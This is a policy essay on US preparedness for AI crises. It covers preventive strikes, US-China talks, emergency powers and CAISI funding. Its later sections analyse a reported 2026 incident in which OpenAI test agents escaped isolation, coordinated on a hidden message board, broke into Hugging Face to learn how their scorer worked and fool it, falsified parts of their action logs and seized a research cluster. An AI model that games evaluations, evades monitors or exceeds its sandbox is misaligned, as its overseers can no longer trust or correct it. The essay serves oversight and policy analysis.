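Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers on March 1, 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The attack shows that data centers are physically vulnerable. But the facilities were in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and Iran was already at war with the United States, so the attack provides little evidence about how a nuclear power would respond to a peacetime strike on its own soil.

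Whether a preventive strike could ever be worthwhile depends on several probabilities multiplied together. Take the earlier alarm, which has a 30 percent chance of being right, and suppose AGI would give China a 20 percent chance of lasting dominance. The chance of Chinese dominance without a strike is then 6 percent. A strike that would prevent it half the time lowers that chance by three percentage points. If the strike also carries a 30 percent risk of a major war, it is worthwhile only if Chinese dominance would be more than ten times as bad as the war.

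A supporter of strikes could instead assume a 90 percent reliable alarm, an 80 percent chance of dominance, a strike that works 90 percent of the time and a 10 percent risk of war. A strike would then be worthwhile if dominance were more than about 15 percent as bad as the war. The argument is thus mostly about how decisive AGI would be and how well anyone could see it coming. Stokes concludes that AGI would not automatically bring dominance and that its arrival might go unobserved, both of which count against a strike.

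Bombing might also fail. Engineers can copy a finished model to other computers within hours, and they would still know how they had built it. A strike would be most effective during training, when the United States would know least about what the finished model could do. If the strike only delayed the project, China would probably resume work in secret and with much less interest in safety.

The best defense of Stokes's recommendation is that an exercise commits nobody to an attack. Officials might reject the option after working through its likely consequences, and without that preparation they might improvise in a crisis. But the RAND exercises suggest that the setup could largely determine what the players conclude. If the organizers tell the players that AGI has arrived and gives the first country a lasting advantage, many players will favor aggressive action. A more useful exercise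 would hide the true state of the Chinese project and include versions in which the alarm is false or the Americans are the ones under attack.

Other people at CNAS took a different approach in a December 2025 commentary in The Dispatch. They described a range of policies that included an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI and had military preemption at one end, and they urged humility.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

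Stokes also recommends discussing AGI through diplomatic channels with China and with American allies. He expects constant tension between rivalry and the need for coordination, and he thinks policymakers will have to manage that tension because they can't resolve it.

The two governments had some experience to build on. According to CSIS, President Biden and President Xi launched a formal dialogue on AI in California in November 2023, a year before their statement on human control of nuclear weapons. When President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Stokes thought that this had improved the prospects for diplomacy, but the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* observed that AI got little attention at the summit compared with subjects such as trade and Taiwan.

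Before that meeting, Stokes and Remler (2026) had urged Trump to raise military AI. They thought the two countries could agree on measures to prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on military technology. They also saw little to lose, because successful talks would reduce the risk of war, and if China withdrew or grandstanded, Washington would look like the responsible party. They paid less attention to a more likely failure, in which both governments keep meeting and claim credit for it but agree on nothing.

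Formal limits on AGI seem much further off. In June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries (*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). The papers in the RAND collection also treat arms control as poorly suited to AGI. Inspectors can count missiles, but a data center can train a medical model one month and a military one the next. A channel for talks needs no inspectors and could still be useful in the second phase, when one government might want to ask about the other's intentions before acting on an alarm.

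CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026) records that Trump and Xi met again at the White House in September. The articles about bombing data centers had appeared earlier that month. At the event that prompted those articles, Stokes had also discussed the coming summit, saying the best he expected on AI was for both sides to find the talks "constructive".

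## From scenarios to plans for government preparedness

Most recommendations in the reports so far deal with one danger at a time. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025), Egan and two colleagues ask what the US government would need in any AI emergency, including one nobody foresaw. They wrote for an administration that wanted few rules. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 relies on private companies to keep the United States ahead, and Vice President JD Vance had warned in February that too many restrictions would mean "paralyzing" a promising technology. Egan and colleagues share that worry and recommend preparation to avoid heavy regulation later.

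### Public risks, private expertise

Government laboratories built the first nuclear weapons, and a Pentagon research agency developed the early internet, so officials understood both technologies from the start. But private companies built modern AI and own almost 94 percent of the AI computing capacity in the United States. Four of them expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025. Egan and colleagues call this "a public problem in private hands" because the government has to protect the country if someone uses a model to attack it, but most of the people who know what the models can do work for the companies.

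The companies can't solve the problem alone because they lack access to the government's classified information. A developer can see how its model answers questions about nuclear weapons, but judging how dangerous the answers are may require that access. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on such assessments since early 2024.

Companies also have commercial reasons to reveal less than they know. Google promised in 2024 to report publicly on what its models could do, but after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro the next year, it took three weeks to publish a brief description and over a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation. Companies can also be criticized for what they disclose, as Anthropic was after it revealed that Claude Opus 4, when told to take initiative, often tried to report serious misconduct by users to the police or journalists. Later tests found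 similar behavior in other leading models. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to help the government test for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because the results might expose it to liability and regulation.

Egan, Michaels and Withers think the government needs three capacities to deal with AI crises. *Situational awareness* means knowing what new models can do and how that affects national security. *Policy agility* is the ability to change rules quickly, and *incident response* is the ability to contain the damage from an accident or attack and learn from it.

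### The nine recommendations in a crisis

The report's nine recommendations are easier to compare when applied to an invented crisis. An AI company is about to release a model that can take over the control systems of water plants. Foreign hackers have stolen a copy, and plants in three states begin to fail.

If the government had followed the first recommendation, CAISI would have tested the model before its planned release and would already know about this ability. Egan and colleagues want CAISI to lead the government's work on AI risks, with a much larger budget. Their second recommendation is to get more information from companies. Congress would protect whistleblowers, so an engineer who saw managers ignore a warning could tell the government without losing their job. Existing laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and ignoring a dangerous ability may be legal. Officials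 would also plan how to make information-sharing and testing compulsory if companies stopped cooperating voluntarily.

The next four recommendations concern decisions in Washington. A working group led by the White House science office and the National Security Council would combine CAISI's test results with intelligence about the hackers. The 9/11 Commission found that agencies had possessed the relevant intelligence before the attacks but hadn't put it together. A policy playbook would list the group's powers. Congress would already know from quarterly reports which powers were missing, so it could act as fast as it did in March 2020, when it negotiated and passed a huge pandemic relief law in slightly over a week. Regular work with allies would help because the stolen model could attack their water plants too.

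The last three deal with the incident itself. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would have added AI to its response instructions with help from AI companies. A new AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center would let those companies and the plants' operators warn each other, and everyone would have rehearsed together. A review board would later establish what had gone wrong. American officials would also know whom to talk to in other countries, including hostile ones.

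CISA's instructions and the information-sharing center would help the water plants most during the crisis. The whistleblower law might do the most good beforehand. It costs little and works even if nobody in government has noticed the danger.

### Playbooks for changing the rules

A federal rule typically takes two to three years from proposal to final version. If a dangerous ability took eight months to spread from an American model to one that anyone can download, roughly the lag CAISI found for DeepSeek, a rule that took two years to finalize would come 16 months too late.

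Egan and colleagues therefore want officials to write policy playbooks before they need them. For each scenario, a playbook would list the government's legal powers and the people officials must notify, with classified sections where necessary. They differ from incident-response playbooks, which cover how technical staff isolate and repair a system. If CAISI found that a model could guide a novice through making a virus, for example, the policy playbook might name the official who calls its developer that day, the law that lets the president demand information from the company, and the agency that asks DNA suppliers to tighten their screening.

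Writing a playbook may be most useful when it shows that the government lacks a power it needs, because Congress would then have time to consider calmly whether to grant it.

Plans of this kind go out of date quickly. The government published its National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and did not substantively revise it for eight years. The administration took 180 days to prepare the AI Action Plan, and in that time the length of the software tasks that AI could complete nearly tripled. The working group would have to revise its playbooks about as often as companies release major models. That is a lot of work, and Egan, Michaels and Withers give a cost only for CAISI's share of their program.

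### The emergency laws

A playbook can only use powers that exist. Egan and colleagues describe several that let the government skip its usual procedures.

| Law or power | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | By declaring an emergency, the president can activate more than 130 powers in other laws. | It grants no powers itself, so one of the other laws has to fit the crisis. |
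| Defense Production Act | The president can direct domestic industry for national defense and demand information from companies. | Congress has to renew it periodically. Its key powers lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress had not renewed them by November 1. |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president can block or regulate dealings with foreigners, such as the sale of computing services. | The emergency must originate at least in substantial part outside the United States. |
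| CISA directives | CISA can order federal civilian agencies to fix or disconnect systems, sometimes within hours. | They exclude military and intelligence systems, and bind private companies only on systems they run for the government. |
| Expedited rulemaking | An agency can issue a rule without first asking for public comment. | The agency must show good cause, and critics accuse agencies of using this power to rush through controversial rules. |

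In the water-plant crisis, CISA could order federal agencies to disconnect vulnerable equipment but could only advise the plants to do so. The law on international emergencies would apply because the hackers are foreign. Presidents have relied on that law in 65 of the 71 emergencies declared since 1976, but it probably wouldn't apply if the model had escaped from an American laboratory by itself, with no foreigner involved.

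The Defense Production Act would be the obvious alternative. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used it to make developers of powerful models report to the government. Critics said he was stretching a defense law to regulate private industry in peacetime. Such an order would be easier to defend during a real emergency, if the law was in force at the time.

None of the five powers clearly allows the government to make an American company switch off a misbehaving model. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions a similar step, in which the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The report doesn't say which law the administration used. The government can evidently act fast without a published playbook, but having one would help companies and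 courts know in advance when it may do so.

### Rehearsing with the companies

Egan and colleagues recommend regular tabletop exercises that bring together agencies, companies and nonprofits. CISA's partnership with industry had already held two on AI, in June and September 2024. At the first, staff from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence worked with people from Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, while officials from Australia, New Zealand, Britain and Canada observed. Both exercises contributed to a guide, published in January 2025, on how companies can voluntarily share information about AI security with CISA.

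The guide is a practical result of the exercises, but it doesn't show that anyone would now respond better. CISA could test this by playing the same scenario before and after changing a plan, to see whether the players decided sooner. The players in RAND's "robot insurgency" exercises wanted a detailed plan before any real crisis, which suggests writing the playbooks first and then using exercises to find their faults.

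Exercises can also make a crisis look simpler than it would be. Organizers usually tell players that AI is responsible, while real officials might spend days trying to identify the cause. Egan, Michaels and Withers want CISA to define "AI incident" to distinguish attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures or misuse of AI that endanger infrastructure. A power cut could belong to any of these categories or have nothing to do with AI.

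They also suggest testing how AI companies would cope with a security crisis, much as regulators test whether banks could survive a recession. Such tests may be more valuable than another discussion among officials, because a company would often be the first to notice a problem.

### A review board with subpoena power

The proposed AI Security Review Board would investigate serious incidents and near misses. It is modeled on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created by executive order in 2021. That board had up to 20 members from federal agencies and companies such as Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike.

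Its best-known investigation concerned Chinese state-backed hackers who broke into US government email accounts through Microsoft's cloud in May 2023. Microsoft struggled to explain the attack, and its blog post that September gave the wrong cause. In April 2024, the board concluded that Microsoft's "security culture was inadequate" and that the company could have avoided the errors that let the hackers in. The public might never have learned this without an outside investigation.

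The board completed only three major investigations. Its members worked part-time, and it had no power to compel companies to share information. Companies became reluctant to do so when the board investigated Chinese intrusions into American telecommunications networks. The Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025, though a senior official said the government would reconstitute the board at the right time.

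Egan and colleagues designed the AI board to avoid these weaknesses. It would have subpoena power, full-time members from government and industry, and clear criteria for choosing incidents. It would publish as much as it could without revealing trade secrets or classified information. Only Congress could grant subpoena power, so a president could not create the full version by executive order.

The board would also offer companies protection from liability in return for cooperation, but Egan, Michaels and Withers don't say how far the protection would extend. If it covered only what a company told the board, victims could still sue using other evidence. If it covered the incident itself, a company could admit negligence and pay no damages, so it would have less reason to be careful.

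Evidence would also be easier to lose than after a plane crash, because an AI company could retrain or delete the model before investigators arrived. The board would need the power to make companies preserve the model and the records of what it did, but the proposal does not mention such a power. Even so, the board is one of the report's best ideas, because companies have little reason to publicize near misses themselves.

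### Talking to China about incidents

Egan and colleagues recommend "Track 1.5" talks with China on responding to AI incidents. Officials, academics and people from industry would meet to compare ways of identifying and containing an incident. Egan, Michaels and Withers cite as a precedent the nuclear accident convention that followed the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. The United States and the Soviet Union, still Cold War rivals, both agreed under it to help after nuclear accidents.

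The proposal is modest, which improves its chances. Neither side would have to describe its best models, and both could use advice on containing a runaway agent. But Washington would also want to know when an accident has happened, which the talks would not cover. The history of Chinese cover-ups that Drexel and Kelley describe suggests that Beijing itself might not know at first. A second treaty from 1986, which requires states to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them, is closer to what the two countries would eventually need.

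CNAS authors disagree about such talks. Remler harshly criticizes people who want safety cooperation with Beijing, while Egan and her co-authors want safeguards for American intelligence but don't think the need for secrecy should rule out cooperation. Their position is stronger as long as the talks stick to methods of response, which give China little it could misuse.

### What CAISI would cost

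Almost all of this relies on CAISI's technical staff. The Biden administration founded CAISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The next year, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and set its present role. OpenAI and Anthropic later credited CAISI and its British counterpart with finding weaknesses in the defenses against people tricking their models into giving dangerous help.

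CAISI has had very little money for this. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024 and kept funding at that level in 2025. A federal technology fund promised another $10 million, but usually expects full repayment within five years. The British institute was due to receive about $88 million in 2026.

Egan and colleagues propose $59.2 million a year. They assume a salary of $190,000, close to the maximum on the main federal pay scale, and add 30 percent of salary for benefits and 50 percent for overhead. Each employee therefore costs $342,000, and a staff of 100 costs $34.2 million. The remaining money is $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing.

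Of the 100 staff, 10 would be cyber experts, 10 would be biologists, and 10 would monitor Chinese Communist Party influence on AI models. Another 20 would be scientists who evaluate models in general. The plan reserves no posts for loss of control or incident response, although the general scientists could cover some of that work.

The salary looks too low, because in November 2025 OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a job on its evaluation team. If CAISI had to pay $285,000, the middle of that range, its total budget would rise to $76.3 million. That is still tiny next to the $109.1 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2024.

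### Would preparedness protect innovation?

Egan and colleagues argue that good preparation would help the AI industry, citing the history of nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years. Yet the Three Mile Island accident killed nobody, and the plant's containment systems worked. Egan and colleagues estimate that accidents and pollution would have killed about 5,300 people in 2024 if the whole world had run on nuclear power, compared with 4.4 million if it had run on coal. A frightening accident could likewise deprive people of AI's benefits for decades, even if it did little direct harm.

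The comparison exaggerates the effect of the accidents. American utilities had already cut reactor orders sharply by the mid-1970s, as growth in electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose. Coal is also the alternative that makes nuclear power look best, and countries that built fewer reactors used gas and hydroelectric power too.

A more serious problem is that the public lost confidence after Three Mile Island even though the plant was regulated and its main safeguard worked. Officials gave conflicting accounts of the danger in the first days, which gave people good reason to doubt that anyone was in control. The case therefore supports playbooks and exercises, which help officials speak clearly and consistently, more than it supports better testing.

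AI would also be harder to stop than nuclear power. A reactor needs a license, a site and billions of dollars, so public opposition can block it in many ways. People can keep using AI after an accident unless the government restricts it. But public trust in AI is already low. In a 2024 Pew survey, twice as many Americans expected AI to harm the country over the next two decades as expected it to help.

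The report's other example, aviation, is more convincing. In the early twentieth century, airlines wanted federal safety rules because passengers were afraid to fly. The agency now called the Federal Aviation Administration took charge in 1958, and air travel grew enormously despite occasional crashes. But those safety rules were compulsory, so if they made people willing to fly, the example supports stronger regulation of AI than Egan, Michaels and Withers propose.

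### Too much regulation, or too little

People who fear overregulation can accept most of the nine recommendations, since measures such as tabletop exercises don't slow anyone down. They are more likely to object to the plan for compulsory testing, because officials might use it after a minor scare and the companies with the most lawyers would find it easiest to comply. Egan and colleagues share some of these concerns. They cite the European Union as a warning, noting that European organizations contributed to just under a fifth of notable AI models in 2021 but only 5.2 percent in 2024. However, the EU's AI Act came into force only in August 2024, so it can explain very little of that fall, though older data rules may have contributed.

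Their best reply to this objection is that failing to prepare a limited rule may lead to a worse one. A Congress with no plan might pass sweeping restrictions in the weeks after a disaster. States would also continue to pass their own laws without a federal one. California, for example, passed a law in September 2025 that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

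Other critics think voluntary arrangements are too weak. Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, wants Congress to combine testing before release with reports of harm afterwards. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by outside testers they choose.

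Even if each of five leading developers independently had a 90 percent chance of cooperating with the government, there would be only a 59 percent chance that all five cooperated. A company that refused might well have the model that the government most needed to see.

Egan and colleagues expect voluntary sharing to become inadequate, but they would make sharing compulsory only after evidence emerged that the voluntary approach was failing. This is the weakest point of their plan, because a company that withholds information also hides the evidence that it is doing so. Whistleblowers would help, but a clear trigger for requirements would help more. For instance, Congress could make testing compulsory as soon as any leading developer refused to give CAISI access to a new model.

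Four months earlier, RAND researchers Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) had gone further on reporting. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, they advise governments to consider making it mandatory to report AI risks and possible incidents. They deal only with loss of control and give developers much more of the work, such as setting up escalation procedures and preparing rapid containment measures. Egan, Michaels and Withers concentrate on who in government would make decisions and under what law. Both plans are necessary, since a president with full legal authority could do little if nobody knew how to stop the system. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and they warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone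 detects the danger.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

The government adopted part of the program in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any reading that would create a licensing requirement. It covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities, so a model that could help with biological weapons but not hacking would fall outside it.

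The order also departs from the recommendation to put CAISI in charge. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers. The order does not mention CAISI, though officials must consult CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Congressional Research Service warned that the arrangement could miss dangers if major developers declined to take part or the review was too short. The White House finalized the details in August but had not published them by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

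CAISI had become weaker. It again received up to $10 million for 2026, which would pay for only 29 employees at $342,000 each, even if it spent nothing on computing. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year, about a third of what Egan and colleagues had proposed. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called this amount insufficient and offered, then withdrew, an amendment for $100 million. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law. The government was running on temporary funding due to expire on December 11, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026) described science budgets for 2027 as unsettled.

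The center also lost two directors. The administration fired the first within days of hiring him in April. The second, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. This could bring the center more influence and money, but critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

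Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury and the security agencies to form a clearinghouse much like the proposed information-sharing center. AI companies and infrastructure operators would help the clearinghouse find software flaws and distribute repairs. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* notes its resemblance to the center in the AI Action Plan. The clearinghouse deals with software flaws, so it would be of little use in a biological emergency. The Congressional Research Service also found it unclear how the government would pay for it.

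The order does not call for tabletop exercises, a review board or incident talks with other countries. Agencies can hold exercises without announcing them, so there may have been more since the two in 2024. Trump and Xi agreed in May to set up a channel for talks on AI, which could lead to discussions of incidents but is not dedicated to them.

A bill in Congress would go further than the administration has. In June, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Developers of designated models would have to report certain dangerous incidents to the Department of Commerce within seven days, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight. In the most serious cases, the department would have to inform Congress within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a summary of the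 bill, lists penalties of up to $2 million per violation, with each further day without a report counting as a separate violation. Egan, Michaels and Withers wanted to hold this kind of compulsory reporting in reserve. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee.

In July, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits. It would also create a confidential channel for reporting incidents. But *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill omits the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft, so an employee could lose their job for using the channel. Both bills will expire unless Congress passes them before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

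## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to do either. The proposals that Egan and colleagues had published eight months earlier can be tested against this incident.

### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. In each one, an agent has to break into software and bring back hidden data as proof. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack, so it ran them with weaker safeguards than its customers get. From July 7, it started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access.

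Some of the problems had no solution. On July 8 an agent stuck on one of these improvised a message board, which others soon found. By July 13 roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for the evaluator METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, accounted for roughly 5 percent, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026).

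The intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13 and did little damage. The agents reached some internal datasets and login credentials, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. The only customer data they compromised were five datasets containing solutions to hacking tests, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. OpenAI (2026) also found that its models had used four accounts on other services. Most of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed failed. One of its employees said publicly that the agents only simulated the destructive commands they tried on its cloud systems (Fortune, 2026). The agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by July 19 they had full control of a research cluster.

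When Hugging Face staff asked leading commercial models to analyze the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The preparedness plans had not considered this problem. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards CAISI had found weak.

### How Scanlon and Egan read it

OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. Six days later, CNAS published *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) by Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan. They saw the incident as proof that AI systems can now take harmful actions against their operators' intent. They asked Washington to advance alignment science, oversee models that companies use only internally, require companies to report incidents, and give CAISI far more money.

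Following OpenAI's first statement, they wrote that the models had done all this to cheat on a test and had gone to Hugging Face for the answers. But the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, published on August 26, found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any problem. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answer legitimately. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

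The agents were still cheating, but the correction matters because an agent that only wants the answer key can stop once it has stolen it. These agents already had the answers and kept going for days because they were trying to deceive whatever was judging them. At least a fifth of those in METR's sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent managed to falsify small parts of those records. They seemed to have the scorer in mind and only rarely tried to deceive people. That is mildly reassuring, although human investigators rely on the same records.

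Scanlon and Egan also mentioned a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes for future versions of itself, and said it was unclear whether the notes were related to the attack. Communication between agents turned out to be central to the attack. It let them pool their work, and some agents gave up any chance of passing their own test to gather information for the others.

OpenAI's later findings support the request for more alignment research. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that attempts to probe the test environment became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model, and that training then reinforced them. Scanlon and Egan wanted the government to bring the companies together on such problems and assure them that sharing alignment work would not break antitrust law.

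But the most immediate remedy already existed in the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with these. That would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers if the agents acted independently, and one agent was enough to start the message board.

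### Who knew, and when

*Situational awareness* was the first capacity that Egan and her colleagues wanted the government to build. In this case OpenAI lacked it too. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI.

- Late May: An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- July 5: After agents cause an outage, the company's security staff open an investigation. Their repairs happen to wipe the board, but the leaders of the response don't grasp that it exists. Testing resumes.
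- July 13: Hugging Face shuts the agents out.
- July 16: Hugging Face announces the attack. It has told law enforcement but doesn't know whose model was responsible.
- July 19: An alarm at OpenAI goes off over suspicious activity on the company's own systems.
- July 20: OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face.

Scanlon and Egan wrote that OpenAI apparently learned of the break-in about a week late, when Hugging Face made it public. Similar accounts relied on Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). By OpenAI's own dates, the delay was nine days from the start of the intrusion. Hugging Face had already called the FBI by then.

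OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight. Still, not running the monitors it already had was a basic failure. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that analyzing the agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring".

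Most of the nine recommendations from 2025 would not have helped in this incident. CAISI could have tested the model before release, but OpenAI had no plans to release it. The White House's voluntary framework has the same gap, because it encourages companies to share their models as close to public release as possible, according to Coleman (2026) in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*. Scanlon and Egan's proposal to cover internal models would close this gap in principle, but it would help less if the government saw a model only after the company had tested its hacking ability, because the danger arose during that test.

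Compulsory reporting has a similar limit, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. California's 2025 law gives large developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). OpenAI went public one day after it made the connection, so that deadline would not have led to earlier disclosure. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may never see them.

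A rule that covered harmless escapes would have been more useful. OpenAI staff had seen both of the important warning signs in late May, six weeks before the attack. If the law had required a report whenever an agent reached the internet without permission, OpenAI would have had to find out what had happened and explain it to the government. Scanlon and Egan came close to proposing this. They wanted companies to report incidents involving internal models and to provide information about the monitoring used to detect them. The second request is the most valuable addition to the 2025 plan because it addresses the failure inside the company. The RAND plan from July 2025 had also addressed that failure by asking developers to set up escalation procedures.

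Better whistleblower protections might also have helped. After the incident, an OpenAI employee told *TIME* that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company.

### What the government could do

The break-in was over by the time federal officials learned that OpenAI was responsible. President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to a Reuters article posted on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. On July 31 the chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI, asking for a briefing and expressing concern that the company had apparently failed to detect and stop the activity in real time (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

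The important remaining decision was whether OpenAI should keep training and testing such models, and OpenAI made it alone. It paused part of its training, locked away the research model and put its largest planned training run on hold. The Center for AI Safety reported that OpenAI also delayed Astra, its next major model, because of concerns about the model's hacking ability. OpenAI had released Astra by September 9. If OpenAI had refused to pause anything, officials would have had few clear powers to force it to, a gap of the kind that a policy playbook is meant to expose in advance.

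The proposed information-sharing center might have helped the most. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13, but OpenAI noticed nothing until July 19. In those six days, the agents were working their way into OpenAI's own systems. If Hugging Face could have sent traces of the attack to every major developer on July 13, OpenAI might have recognized its own agents and stopped them before they took over the research cluster. OpenAI would have had to check its logs promptly, and it may not have done so, given its record that month.

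The final White House framework, presented to companies in early August, still included no process for reporting incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### Who investigated

Egan and her colleagues had wanted a review board with subpoena power. Without one, the only outside investigation took place on terms OpenAI had agreed to.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data, and it gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. But the agreement limited them to seven questions and mostly to a single week in July. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes every removal that was important to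 their conclusions. They couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI to read it, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and disclosed that this affected some of their choices in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with legal powers would not have to worry about being invited back, so this is the clearest case in which one of the 2025 proposals would have made a difference.

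An investigation like METR's would also be expensive. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The $5 million a year that Egan and her colleagues wanted for CAISI's computing would pay for about twelve investigations of this size if CAISI spent it on nothing else. Scanlon and Egan were right to connect incident reports to CAISI's budget, because reports are little use to an agency that can't afford to examine them.

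### Is a small incident evidence for a large one?

Drexel and Withers's ranking of crises would place the incident far below a catastrophe. Nobody died, and two companies and their contractors dealt with it. By comparison, California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident (summarized in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*). The ranking also depends on how well a government copes. This incident hardly tested any government, so it provides little evidence about whether the US government would mismanage a serious AI crisis.

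Scanlon and Egan nevertheless wrote that future failures will have far greater consequences as models become more capable, and, more cautiously, that there is no guarantee the next incident will be so contained. The cautious claim is obviously true, but the stronger one needs an argument, because a small accident can have only some of the causes of a large one.

For a loss of control to become a catastrophe, agents would have to escape, go unnoticed for days, be willing to do grave harm, and defeat the people trying to stop them. To use made-up numbers, someone in 2025 might have put the chances of these at 10, 20, 1 and 10 percent for a large testing program, each assuming the ones before it. The chance of all four is then one in 50,000. After July, the same person might raise the first two chances to 90 and 70 percent, which makes the result about one in 1,600. A harmless incident can therefore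 reasonably make someone think a catastrophe is about thirty times more likely than before, but still unlikely. The disagreement is now about whether agents would be willing to do grave harm. If the chance of that is 10 percent instead of 1, the result is about one in 160.

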